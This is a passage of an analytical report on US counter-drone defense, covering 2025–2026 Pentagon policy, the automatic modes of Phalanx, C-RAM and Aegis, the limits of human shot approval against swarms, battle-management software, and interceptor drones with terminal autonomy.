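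On December 8, 2025, Hegseth signed a policy that replaced about ten older memorandums and gave commanders of bases in the United States more freedom to act against drones. They can now act beyond the base's fence line, though the Army expects them to coordinate first. The Pentagon fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* says officials avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" so that commanders could use their own judgment. Commanders had 60 days to issue procedures for their installations.

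This freedom helps a commander who wants to approve shots quickly, but it helps less with automating them. Commanders are supposed to weigh the "totality of circumstances," and that judgment is hard to turn into fixed limits for software. The fact sheet allows all types of counter-drone system to be considered and neither permits nor rules out automatic engagement.

The policy also counts unauthorized surveillance of a designated facility as a threat, so a commander may order a crew to shoot down a drone that is only watching the base. The directive's local-defense exemption may not cover such drones, so a gun might need senior review before it could fire on them autonomously, even when a crew has permission to shoot.

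So far, the pace of incursions at home gives commanders little reason to want automatic fire. Breaking Defense reports 230 drone incursions over US military installations in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in the year after, or slightly more than one a day across the country. Some operators are reckless rather than hostile. A person can usually consider such cases one at a time, and a wrong shot could fall on an American town. Federal agencies agreed in November 2026 to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026). A mass attack on a US base would make the case for automatic fire much stronger.

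### What the October 2026 memorandum changed

The memorandum that Hegseth signed on September 28 and released on October 2 mainly speeds up the approvals a unit needs before it can use counter-drone equipment. Newsroom America describes its main terms in *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026):

- If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.
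- An official who denies a request to use a counter-drone system must record the reason and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401.
- The services may not put a system through a second weapons safety review if its configuration and use case are the same, unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.

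Officials can also grant interim or conditional approvals when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. But the memorandum does not change the rules for operational use, including those under section 130i.

The corrected November copy changes who handles legal reviews but does not seem to alter any of this. Neither Newsroom America's account of the original nor Vincent's reports on the two versions mention automatic engagement.

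The memorandum could still affect automation indirectly. Officials must explain a refusal, and the published accounts describe no similar duty to explain an approval, so a doubtful official may find it easier to approve. The limit on repeat safety reviews could matter more. If reviewers cleared a gun only for manual fire, switching to the automatic mode arguably changes the configuration or the use case and should require a new review. The answer is less clear if reviewers cleared the automatic mode for a remote desert outpost and a unit at a base beside a busy airport wants to rely on that review. The gun and its settings would be the same, but the air traffic looks like a material change that creates a new risk.

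## Automatic firing modes of Phalanx and C-RAM guns

The Phalanx has had an automatic mode since it went to sea in 1980. The Navy wanted a gun that could stop an anti-ship missile just before it hit, and Kunstmann (2025), in the Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems*, writes that such weapons were created for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times." Martin (2007), in *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, a presentation for the manufacturer Raytheon, says the Army's land-based version shares 99.9 percent of its gun-mount hardware with the naval gun. The naval gun is therefore a fair guide to what the Army's gun can do, though not to how soldiers use it.

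### Where manual mode stops

In Martin's outline, the gun goes through six steps: search, assign, track, recommend fire, fire and assess the kill. One radar searches the sky around the ship. When it detects something, the computer judges whether the object is a threat and assigns it to another radar, which tracks it precisely enough to aim the gun. According to the reference site NavWeaps, in automatic mode the 1988 Block 1 version ranks the first six threats it detects at about 10,000 yards and engages them at 4,000. The engagement distance is well beyond the gun's effective range of about 1,600 yards, presumably because a missile keeps approaching while the gun corrects its aim.

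In manual mode, the computer signals "recommend fire" when it identifies a threat worth shooting at, and the operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires without waiting for the operator, though the operator can override it.

While the gun fires, its radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer measures the gap between them and adjusts the aim. When the gun stops firing in automatic mode, the computer assesses whether the target has been destroyed. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 20 seconds at the highest rate of fire, so later versions match the length of each burst to the type of target.

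"Manual" is a slightly misleading word for the mode in which the operator accepts or declines a target that the computer has already classified as a threat, since the operator doesn't find the target or aim the gun. The operator's decision can still be valuable, because the operator may know something the radar can't show, such as that a helicopter is due back. In automatic mode, an operator with the same knowledge has to interrupt the gun, and one who took two seconds to react would stop it after 100 to 150 rounds.

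The ship's commanders choose the mode. A Navy training slide published by the Federation of American Scientists, *WEAPON POSTURE 1*, allows automatic engagement "at command discretion." The Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which combines data from several sensors, offers a similar choice for a set of weapons. According to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the system can either recommend that operators engage or fire the weapons itself.

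### Why a slow drone is harder to classify than a missile

The Navy does not publish the limits the computer applies to a tracked object. According to general descriptions of the gun, the computer checks whether the object is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum. Martin describes a similar test for a land base, where the gun engages objects in flight that could reach the defended area.

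An anti-ship missile passes these tests easily because it flies straight at the ship at hundreds of miles an hour, and almost nothing friendly does that. A propeller-driven attack drone may fly at about 100 miles an hour, a normal speed for a helicopter or light airplane too. A minimum speed of 200 miles an hour would exclude the drone, but if the crew lowered the minimum to 80 to catch it, helicopters and light airplanes would also pass the speed test.

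Heading doesn't distinguish drones from friendly aircraft well either. A drone can circle, or approach indirectly and turn toward the base only at the end, so for much of its flight it may not seem to threaten anything. A friendly helicopter coming in to land flies directly at the base. A slow drone also stands out less than a missile does to the gun's search radar, which is designed to pick out moving objects from the echoes of waves and hills.

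The Army's version was originally used against targets even easier to recognize than missiles. A mortar shell has no engine and follows a predictable arc, unlike any friendly aircraft, so the computer can work out where it will land. The Army lost much of this advantage when it began to use the gun against drones, because a drone under power can change course and the computer can't reliably predict where it will land.

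The gun can hit slow aircraft, but the difficulty is telling which ones are hostile. Martin listed drones, helicopters and "slow civilian aircraft" among the threats a base's defenses had to be able to defeat, and Raytheon had tested the Phalanx against several types of helicopter and a small propeller transport.

### The infrared camera and surface mode

The Block 1B version, which the Navy first installed operationally in 2000, added an infrared camera and a surface mode for small boats and for low, slow or hovering aircraft. A drone has more in common with those targets than with a missile. According to *Last line of defense*, a product page from Raytheon's parent company, RTX, the new control stations let operators track and identify a target visually before they engage it. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) lists the camera together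 with a "man-in-the-loop."

This suggests that the designers expected a person to look at slow targets before the gun fired, but the gun may still be able to fire at them automatically. Martin lists "man-in-the-loop, autonomous or integrated operation" for Block 1B as a whole. *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a brochure from the gun's manufacturer, General Dynamics, advertises completely autonomous operation from search to kill assessment. Neither company specifies whether autonomous operation includes the surface mode. Both were selling the weapon, so their descriptions are better evidence of what it can do than of how crews use it.

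The camera also has to show the target early enough for the operator to respond. The Phalanx has a short range, so the picture may be clear by the time a drone is close enough to shoot, but the operator then has little time to act.

### How an Aegis captain sets conditions in advance

A captain has finer choices with Aegis, the combat system that connects the main radar and missiles on US cruisers and destroyers. Paul Scharre describes its four settings in *Army of None*:

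| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track | Directs the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the process | Takes a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet set conditions | Nothing more, but can stop the engagement |

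Only Auto-Special fires without further approval, despite the name of the setting above it.

The Navy calls the conditions "doctrine statements." A ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors begin writing them months before a deployment, based on the weapons they expect to face, and the captain approves them. Each statement can cover a different kind of threat. A captain might require a person to act before the ship fires at an aircraft but let it fire automatically at cruise missiles, which leave less time to respond. The crew can group the statements so that one button activates all of them in a mass attack.

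When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew tests the statements with the weapons disabled to see whether anything nearby would trigger them in peacetime. Only the captain may activate the statements for live use, but the captain can delegate this authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's combat center during a watch. Someone must also turn a key before any weapon can fire.

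Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage, had a team demonstrate the settings to Scharre in a simulator. On manual, they launched a missile in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. On Auto-Special, the missile launched a few seconds after the officer turned the key, and he immediately turned it back. In a final run, they let the computer fire a missile and then destroyed it in flight. The Navy staged this demonstration at a training center, so it is better evidence of the procedure than of how a crew would manage under attack.

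Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months without activating any doctrine. He thought manual control works well against one or two missiles, but a watch of ten or twelve people could miss something if cruise missiles came from several directions while they were also fighting small boats and controlling aircraft. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, gives the same reason for the automatic modes of Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile system. He adds that crews can quickly return both systems to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

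Commanders could apply the same idea to a base by letting a gun fire automatically at rockets and mortar shells, which don't look like anything friendly, but requiring approval to fire at anything slow enough to be a helicopter. That would work only if the gun's software could distinguish the two groups, and public descriptions of the Phalanx don't show whether crews can set conditions that precisely.

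### The gun on land

US commanders in Iraq urgently requested protection against rockets and mortars in June 2004. The land-based Phalanx reached its first base there in May 2005, according to the Pentagon test office's report *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*. The gun is part of a network. An Army handbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes separate radars that detect incoming fire, an air-defense command system, an alarm, and the Phalanx to intercept what it can. The gun can get its first cue from another radar or find a target with its own radar.

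The Army had to replace the Navy's solid metal rounds with self-destructing shells because the solid rounds could kill someone where they landed, which is a smaller concern over open sea. Martin claims on one slide that the change "eliminates" collateral damage and on another only that it "reduces" it. The weaker claim is easier to believe, because fragments still fall and a fuze can fail.

Crews can also program sectors in which the gun will not fire, such as a runway approach, and adjust them as conditions change. This protects friendly aircraft even if the computer has misidentified them, as long as they stay in those sectors. But the gun will not fire at enemy drones there either, and the militias in Iraq and Syria learned to exploit this kind of gap. Crews could improve protection by lifting the restriction between landings, but they would have to restore it before each one.

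Martin's diagram of a site marks the connection to an IFF radar or to the base's command system as optional. Without either connection, the gun's computer would have only its own sensors and the programmed sectors to keep it from firing automatically at a friendly aircraft. The diagram dates from 2007 and shows a product for sale, so the Army may well connect every gun today, as the handbook's description of the wider network suggests. But a connection helps only if the friendly aircraft answers the IFF signal or somebody has entered its flight into the system.

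### Whether soldiers approve each shot

None of the public Army or manufacturer documents found for this report establishes whether a US crew must approve every C-RAM engagement, and the available accounts differ.

Martin offers buyers a choice between human approval and autonomous operation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx among weapons that can select and engage targets themselves under defined conditions. Both descriptions concern what the gun can do, while NavWeaps comes closer to describing how it is used. According to NavWeaps, C-RAM detects an incoming round, switches on warning lights and "authorizes" the gun to open fire. NavWeaps doesn't mention a soldier, but its account is a short summary of the early system and may simply leave the operator out.

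In their Modern War Institute article, Ferguson and Lemler describe a different process at their bases, where an officer called a battle captain identified each track and then chose how to defeat it, with the land-based Phalanx as one option. Their account is the best public evidence on drones because both men commanded bases that were under attack. However, it covers only one brigade's deployment and doesn't include a rule for the gun.

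Both accounts could be true. A mortar shell leaves only seconds to respond and doesn't resemble anything friendly, so a crew has good reason to use automatic mode against it. A drone usually leaves more time and is easier to confuse with a friendly aircraft, so the same crew might insist on approving the shot. A base that faces rockets and drones on the same night would then have to decide which mode to leave the gun in. Pentagon policy would allow either mode under the local-defense exemption.

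### Use against drones in Iraq

The brigade's commanders valued the gun because it responded faster and cost less to fire than missiles, but they found its range "uncomfortably close." It was a last resort for drones that got past the Coyote interceptors. A crew that waited for a drone to come within a kilometer had little chance to try anything else if the gun missed.

In March 2026, the guns defended the US embassy in Baghdad against drones flown by Iranian-backed militias. Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM Proves Counter-Drone Role Against Iranian Drone Attack* reports that they shot down incoming threats, and credits the infrared camera with helping to distinguish small drones at low altitude over a crowded city. The trade outlet relies on unnamed defense sources and gives no count of hits or misses. It describes the system as able to engage autonomously but does not say whether the embassy's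 crew used it that way, so the fighting is evidence that the gun works against drones but provides almost no information about automatic mode.

### The gun's record at sea

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx never fired. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who investigated, found that the gun was in stand-by throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual mode (U.S. Navy, 2018, redacted). Its operator had left for the toilet at about 8:50 p.m., and the first missile hit at about 9:09.

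Within days of the attack, the ship's captain gave a different account, telling reporters that the crew had been switching the gun from manual to automatic (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). Sharp's finding deserves more weight because he took testimony from the crew and examined the ship's systems.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* (1988) concludes that the gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship broadside, since the missiles came in near the edge of the area the gun couldn't cover. It is also uncertain whether the gun would have worked properly. Sharp found that a badly connected wire had made it fail one of its tests intermittently, and that the crew had not fired it since March 22.

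The case shows that an automatic mode helps only if someone recognizes the danger early enough to turn it on. The tactical action officer had been following the Iraqi aircraft but expected it to fly past. Leaving the gun on automatic all the time would have avoided that problem, but it would have risked firing on Iraqi aircraft, which the United States did not regard as hostile and which flew over American ships every day.

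In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm missile at the battleship USS Missouri. The missile passed close behind the ship before the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*. Missouri's four Phalanx guns did not fire, although the crew had switched them to automatic, as The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts. One possible reason is that the missile was no longer heading for the ship.

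Later, the crew of another British destroyer saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, and warned that a missile was probably on its way. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and locked on to the chaff and fired, hitting Missouri with some of the rounds. The Navy called the damage superficial, according to The War Zone. The U.S. Department of Defense's list, *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, counts one Gulf War incident involving a Phalanx, presumably this one.

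Jarrett's gun fired at a target that its computer had classified as a threat, as automatic mode allows. An operator in manual mode might have noticed that the target was chaff, but would also have heard the false warning that Missouri's crew believed. A no-fire sector covering Missouri would have been a more reliable safeguard, provided the crew kept updating it as the ships moved.

In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri used its Phalanx to shoot down a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for the ship's gunners during an exercise in the Pacific. Both aviators ejected and survived. The usual explanation is that an officer ordered the gun to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within range. If so, the accident was due more to that order than to the gun's automatic mode. Human permission gives little protection when the gun fires at a different target from the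 one the person intended.

In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship in the Red Sea, US officials told CNN. The Navy bought the gun for this kind of attack. A missile that close is only seconds away, so automatic mode would have been the natural choice, but it is unclear from the officials' account whether the computer or a sailor fired.

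## Attack speed, swarm size and the limits of human approval

The Navy gave the Phalanx an automatic mode because a missile leaves a sailor almost no time to react. Supporters of automatic fire now make a similar argument about drones. Anduril warns of small drones that attack by the hundreds, "striking before human decision loops close," in marketing text carried by Magazine Industry USA's *Anduril Lattice is the U.S. Army's new battle command system*. A single drone might arrive before anyone can approve a shot, or a large group might need more approvals than a crew has time to give. A rough calculation shows when each is likely.

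### How long a crew has to decide

The decision window is the time a crew has to approve a shot after allowing for the other steps:

**Decision window = (usable detection distance ÷ speed) − identification time − weapon flight time**

The usable distance starts where the radar has a steady track, which may be well inside its advertised range. It ends at the closest point where the crew can safely hit the drone. The table puts that point at the base or ship itself, which overstates the usable distance.

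| | Small quadcopter | One-way attack drone | Sea-skimming missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection distance | 1 mile (assumed) | 4 miles | 15 miles (assumed) |
| Speed | 40 mph (assumed) | 115 mph | 650 mph (assumed) |
| Time until arrival | 90 seconds | 125 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Identification | 30 seconds (assumed) | 30 seconds (assumed) | 10 seconds (assumed) |
| Weapon flight | 10 seconds (assumed) | 20 seconds (assumed) | 15 seconds (assumed) |
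| **Decision window** | **50 seconds** | **75 seconds** | **58 seconds** |

The attack drone is an Iranian Shahed-136, which has a speed of 115 mph according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. Its distance, four miles, is the range of most of the radars that the 10th Mountain Division's brigade used in Iraq and Syria. The quadcopter's distance falls within the one to four kilometers that Brigadier General Ross gave as an example when he described searching for a cheap radar, according to Vincent's *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (2026). The missile's distance is a guess at how far away a ship's radar can detect something just above the waves before the curve of the earth hides it.

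The missile is about sixteen times as fast as the quadcopter, but the crew has slightly more time to respond to it because the ship detects it much farther away. Whether a person can approve the shot therefore depends on detection distance as well as speed.

The window also varies a great deal among attack drones. Of the two models the brigade mainly faced, a Shahed-101 at 75 mph leaves 142 seconds and a Quasef at 230 mph leaves only 13, given the same four-mile radar and assumptions. The soldiers gave up waiting for a camera picture, and one joked that if you wait to see the drone, you would "see it all the way to the crash." If the crew could identify the Quasef in five seconds instead of 30, the window would grow to 38 seconds, which helps explain why they stopped waiting.

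Pettyjohn and Campbell write that the radars, which had a four-mile range, gave defenders less than a minute for the whole process. At the speeds they list, a drone would take 63 to 192 seconds to fly four miles, so the radars' range can't fully explain why defenders had so little time. Many of the drones flew below 100 feet or behind high ground, so the crews probably detected them much closer than four miles.

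Late detection can leave no time for human approval. If someone launches a quadcopter a quarter of a mile from the base, it arrives in about 23 seconds, less than the 40 seconds needed for identification and weapon flight in the table. An automatic weapon that identified the drone almost instantly might still stop it, but not if the radar never detected it.

### When one operator falls behind

Dividing the window by the time each decision takes gives the number of drones one operator can handle:

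**Operator capacity = decision window ÷ seconds per decision**

Suppose each decision takes ten seconds, and other crew members identify the drones in parallel. If the targets arrive together, one operator can approve shots at no more than five quadcopters, seven Shahed-136s, five missiles or one of the fast Quasef drones.

These numbers fall quickly if one person has to do everything. An operator who spends 30 seconds identifying each Shahed and another 10 deciding whether to shoot can handle only two. Leaving time for a second shot at each drone would also lower the total.

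One operator can handle more drones when they arrive further apart. If the Shaheds arrive five seconds apart, the operator gains five seconds with each drone after the first and can handle 14 instead of seven. At ten seconds apart, the operator can keep up for as long as the attack lasts. The total number of drones can therefore be misleading. The brigade's largest attack had five Shahed-136s, but they were about 15 minutes apart, so one person could have handled them easily.

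The next table returns to Shaheds that arrive together and changes one part of the defense at a time.

| Arrangement | Decision window | What the operators can handle | Where they saturate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, four-mile radar | 75 seconds | 7 drones | 8th drone |
| Two operators, four-mile radar | 75 seconds | 14 drones | 15th drone |
| One operator, 12-mile radar | 326 seconds | 32 drones | 33rd drone |
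| One operator approving groups, 30 seconds each (assumed) | 75 seconds | 2 groups of any size | 3rd group |
| One operator supervising automatic fire | 75 seconds | Can check 7 drones | 8th drone goes unchecked |

Tripling the detection distance helps more than doubling the staff. Identification and weapon flight take the same time however early the crew detects the drone, so all the time gained goes into the decision window. A second operator doubles capacity only if the two divide the targets without overlap. More operators also need more room. Ferguson and Lemler note in their Modern War Institute article that commanders of mobile units are under pressure to make their command posts smaller, which leaves little room for teams as large as the brigade's.

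No realistic number of people could approve every shot against the largest swarms that planners imagine. For a tabletop exercise about a war over Taiwan, Pettyjohn and Campbell's team scripted an attack by about 220 small drones. If each operator handled five drones, a base would need 44 operators. Another scripted attack used three waves of six propeller-driven drones, two minutes apart. One operator could deal with each wave in a minute, before the next arrived. The exercise tested where players placed their defenses and did not time anyone approving shots, so these operator workloads are only estimates.

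A base's weapons may reach their limit before its operator does. A Shahed-136 takes about 19 seconds to cross the last kilometer, which is roughly the reach of the land-based Phalanx. Assuming the gun needs five seconds to aim at each drone, fire and check the result, it can stop three. The operator could have approved seven by then, since approvals can come before the drones are in range. Automating the approval would therefore do little for a base with one gun, because the gun would still be too slow. Missile supply can also be a limit, since a launcher for the Coyote interceptor holds four.

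### Approving a swarm as a group

An operator can save time by giving one approval for a whole swarm. If the drones make up a specific target group, Pentagon policy still treats this as a person selecting the targets. Once the operator approves, the software assigns a weapon to each drone.

Approving an attack on a whole group of drones at once works best when they fly close together, far from any friendly aircraft, and the radar can track each one continuously. The operator has to be reasonably sure that everything in the group is hostile. Thirty drones coming from one direction over empty desert might meet that test, but the same drones near a runway might not, because a friendly drone could be among them.

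Attackers can adapt by splitting up. If 30 Shaheds approach in six groups from different directions, an operator who takes 30 seconds per group needs three minutes but has only 75 seconds. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to mix drones with cruise and ballistic missiles that arrive from several directions and at different speeds, which would make it harder to judge an attack as one group.

Under supervised automatic fire, the weapons don't wait for an operator's approval. But an operator who needs ten seconds to judge a drone before approving a shot also needs ten seconds to decide whether to stop one. With 30 Shaheds, the operator can check seven, leaving 23 unchecked. If the operator must approve each shot, unchecked drones may hit the base, whereas a weapon that fires unless stopped may shoot down an unchecked friendly aircraft. A commander choosing between the two modes has to decide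 which mistake is more likely that night and which would be worse.

### Software that pairs weapons with targets

An operator may spend much of the ten seconds choosing a weapon and working the controls. Battle-management software can do these tasks instead. It combines tracks from several sensors, ranks the threats and matches each one to an available weapon, a step called weapon-target pairing.

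Since 2020, the US military has relied on Northrop Grumman's Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control (FAAD C2) to connect its counter-drone systems. In October 2024 the company announced an addition, the Advanced Battle Manager. A spokesperson said it could produce an engagement plan in under a quarter of a second, according to Breaking Defense's *Northrop Grumman adds AI to Army's command system for counter-drone defense*. Northrop said it had trained the algorithms on years of live-fire data and tested them in Arizona that spring and summer. Unmanned Airspace's *Northrop Grumman launches AI-based C-UAS system to address complex swarm threats* reports that the software paired targets with both kinetic and non-kinetic weapons in the tests, and that the design lets an operator act on a plan with one click on a tablet.

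Simpler software could save a lot of time. The brigade's early software took up to fourteen clicks per engagement. If each click took a second and the operator needed five more seconds to think, the operator could engage three drones in a 75-second window. Cutting the fourteen clicks to one would raise that to twelve, with a person still approving every shot. Part of the apparent limit on human judgment therefore comes from the software's menus.

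Northrop's spokesperson said in 2024 that the Army would deploy the Advanced Battle Manager "shortly," but there appears to be no public confirmation that it did. The Army has since chosen a competitor, Anduril, to provide new counter-drone fire control, as Ames (2025) announced in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*. Colonel Guy Yelverton, who leads the Army's counter-drone product office, had said the winner of that competition would replace FAAD C2, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril for counter-drone fire control system* (2025).

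That makes a wide rollout of the Advanced Battle Manager for drone defense unlikely. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Anduril Wins Army Counter-UAS Fire-Control Competition* (2025), the Army plans to introduce the new software in stages, and FAAD C2 also connects defenses against aircraft, rockets and mortars. In 2026, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 chose Anduril's Lattice software as its common counter-drone command system under an $87 million order, according to COTS Journal's *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*.

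Northrop had entered a newer system, AiON, in the competition. In *Tackling the Drone Threat with Next-Generation Technology*, an article on the company's website, Tadjdeh says AiON demonstrated "full autonomous engagements" in Arizona and that any Pentagon organization may buy it without another competition. Anduril reported four kills in four attempts in its own Arizona trial, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025). Northrop's trial also consisted of four engagements. Both companies showed that their software can work, but four engagements are little evidence of how it would perform against a swarm of 50.

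Defense-Aerospace says the Army's new software can "recommend or assign" weapons. If the software only recommends a weapon, a person still decides whether to fire. Even if it assigns one automatically, the crew can require approval before the weapon fires. The published descriptions don't specify which setting crews will use.

### How approval can become a formality

Suppose the software presents a plan for 30 drones and the operator has ten seconds to accept it. That leaves a third of a second for each drone, barely longer than the Advanced Battle Manager would take to write the whole plan. The operator can check whether the plan looks roughly normal but can't judge each of the 30 targets. If one of them is a friendly drone returning early, the operator will probably approve it as a target along with the rest.

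*Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*, an opinion piece in the Columbus Free Press, warns that software like this could make human authorization a formality. It offers little evidence that this has already happened, but the concern is reasonable. Operators have few reasons to look closely at plans that are nearly always right, and over-trust in automation became a concern after Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

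Even with enough time, an operator who sees only the same track data as the computer may have no basis for disagreeing with it. In that case, requiring approval adds delay but little safety. Approval adds more safety if the operator also has a camera picture or a radio link to the control tower.

Screen design also affects how carefully operators review targets. If approving all 30 targets takes one click and removing one takes six, a hurried operator will tend to approve them all. A better screen would list the doubtful tracks separately and show them first. The operator could approve the 27 clear targets together and spend most of the ten seconds on the other three. Northrop says its software avoids friendly tracks, but this protects only aircraft that the system recognizes as friendly.

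### What limited defenders in Iraq, Syria and the Red Sea

The soldiers in Iraq and Syria said their biggest obstacle was detecting drones early enough. Ferguson and Lemler report that crews detected some of the larger drones when they were several minutes away, but others when they were only seconds away, because high ground or busy air traffic had hidden them.

Defenders at al-Asad intercepted 39 drones in a row, which is the best evidence that people can approve each shot successfully if they get enough warning. They used the same manual procedure as the brigade's other bases but had radars that could detect drones at 12 miles. Al-Asad also stands on flat ground and had more layers of defense, so the radars may not fully explain its success.

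Crews also lost time for reasons that had little to do with approval. The early missiles took what Ferguson and Lemler call an "uncomfortable amount of time" to prepare for launch. Slow identification at al-Tanf and the dismissed radar signal at Tower 22 each let a drone through. Coyote interceptors were so scarce that the brigade moved them between bases almost daily. None of these cases involved too many drones for a person to approve each shot, because most attacks consisted of one or two.

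Ships in the Red Sea had less time. Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney said that many engagements lasted "anywhere from 9 to 20 seconds" from start to finish. A missile at 650 mph covers 1.6 to 3.6 miles in that time, far less than the 15 miles assumed above. The difference may be because some of the weapons were faster, the ship detected them late, or Robertson counted only from when the crew began to engage. In any of these cases, an operator would have had time for one or two decisions at most. Robertson's account is the strongest combat evidence for automatic fire, but it covers both missiles and drones, and he did not say how often his crew used an automatic setting.

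Crews at sea had more time for some decisions. The Houthis, the Yemeni group behind the attacks, once fired four ballistic missiles at the destroyer USS Stockdale without warning. The ship intercepted three, and the fourth was going off course, "so they let it go." Eleven minutes later, the ship's radar detected a slower threat, probably a cruise missile. Fighters from a carrier more than 500 miles away shot it down.

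Ammunition became a problem over the whole campaign. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the Navy fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s, 20 SM-3s and 20 smaller Evolved Seasparrow missiles, which together cost more than a billion dollars. Navy Secretary John Phelan called the remaining stockpiles "dangerously low." The Navy usually fires about two missiles at each incoming missile, and a ship cannot easily reload its missile tubes at sea.

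The shortage arose partly because crews needed time. Retired Rear Admiral Fred Pyle said crews engage a threat as far away as possible "to give yourself decision space." Expensive long-range missiles leave time to try again if the first shot misses. Crews could save missiles by waiting to use cheaper guns at close range, but they would have less time to decide, which would strengthen the case for automatic fire.

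### What officials and analysts want to automate

Army officials have argued for better software mainly because they expect larger attacks. UAS Vision's *US Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* quotes a warning that as the threat grows, "a single operator conducting air defense operations may be overwhelmed." Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said in November 2025 that drone defenses must be "software-centric and adaptable above all else," and must serve both a base commander and a platoon leader on the move. According to C-UAS Hub, Ross said in 2026 that testing had shown the need for a common command system.

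None of these statements calls for weapons to fire without approval. Miller and Ross were talking about connecting equipment and adapting it quickly. The warning about an overwhelmed operator supports more automation of some kind, but the military could respond with a clearer display, a second operator or a single approval for a group of drones.

Pettyjohn and Campbell agree with the officials about software. They write that the current "sequential, manual, one-at-a-time process" will fail against larger attacks, and they want AI to speed up identification and engagement. But they think the military has too few sensors and interceptors. The Army bought only 203 Coyotes in 2023, fewer than the 220 drones their exercise used in a single attack. They warn that even with AI, defenses that stop drones one at a time will eventually run out of ammunition or fail to re-aim fast enough.

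Ferguson and Lemler pointed to more ordinary problems: cumbersome software, unexplained safety settings, and test drones that were easier to shoot down than real ones. The Army could fix all of these and still have a person approve every shot. But they worried that a slow interface would be deadly in a swarm attack, and they expected a larger war to bring as many attacks in a few days as the brigade had faced in four months.

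The combat record so far supports spending first on earlier detection, faster identification and more ammunition. The case for automatic fire is strong when a base faces missiles, or large groups of drones that arrive together, and has enough weapons to engage them. Automating the alarm is easier to justify, because a false alarm sends people to shelter for a few minutes, while a mistaken shot could bring down a friendly helicopter. An alarm can also save lives. Ferguson and Lemler say that the brigade's bunkers saved everyone who reached them, even when drones hit the bunkers directly.

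## Interceptor drones and guided munitions that home on their own

The Army dealt with part of its ammunition shortage in 2026 by buying cheap interceptor drones. Within about eight days of the start of US operations against Iran on February 28, it had bought 13,000 Merops interceptors at about $15,000 each, according to Defense Daily's *Army Bought 13,000 MEROPS Interceptors After Iran Operations Began, Driscoll Says*. A Coyote costs more than eight times as much. Merops is a small fixed-wing drone that soldiers can launch from a truck. It rams an attacking drone or explodes beside it.

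A person or a machine has to steer a cheap interceptor into a moving target. Brett Velicovich, president of the American company Powerus, says Ukraine can fly most of its interceptors by hand because it has entire brigades of experienced pilots, which other countries lack (Terrill, 2026, *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors*). One solution is terminal autonomy, which lets the interceptor find and home on its target in the last phase of flight without an operator's guidance.

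Powerus sells interceptors that use both approaches. A pilot flies its Guardian 1 all the way to the target. Guardian 2 launches toward a drone that a radar has detected, but a pilot has to complete the attack. Guardian 3, which the company unveiled in October 2026, can find and strike a drone on its own. Velicovich has a commercial interest in saying that pilots are scarce, but a force that buys thousands of interceptors in a week can't train thousands of expert pilots as quickly.

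### How control passes from the operator to the interceptor

An engagement usually starts with a ground radar. Merops can take tracks from several types of radar, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army deploys Ukrainian Merops anti-drone system against Iranian Shahed drones*. The Army's fixed-site system for the Coyote combines two radars, a camera and the FAAD C2 command network, Janes reports. The operator picks a track on the screen and approves the launch, which is often the last time a person chooses the target.

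During the middle part of an interceptor's flight, its own sensor, called a seeker, may not be able to detect the drone yet. Radar guides the interceptor to an area where the seeker can lock on, as Yanushevsky explains in *Testing Guidance Laws Performance*. The volume of sky in which the seeker can pick up a target is called its acquisition basket. Because the drone keeps moving after the interceptor launches, the interceptor needs radar updates to arrive with the right drone in its basket.

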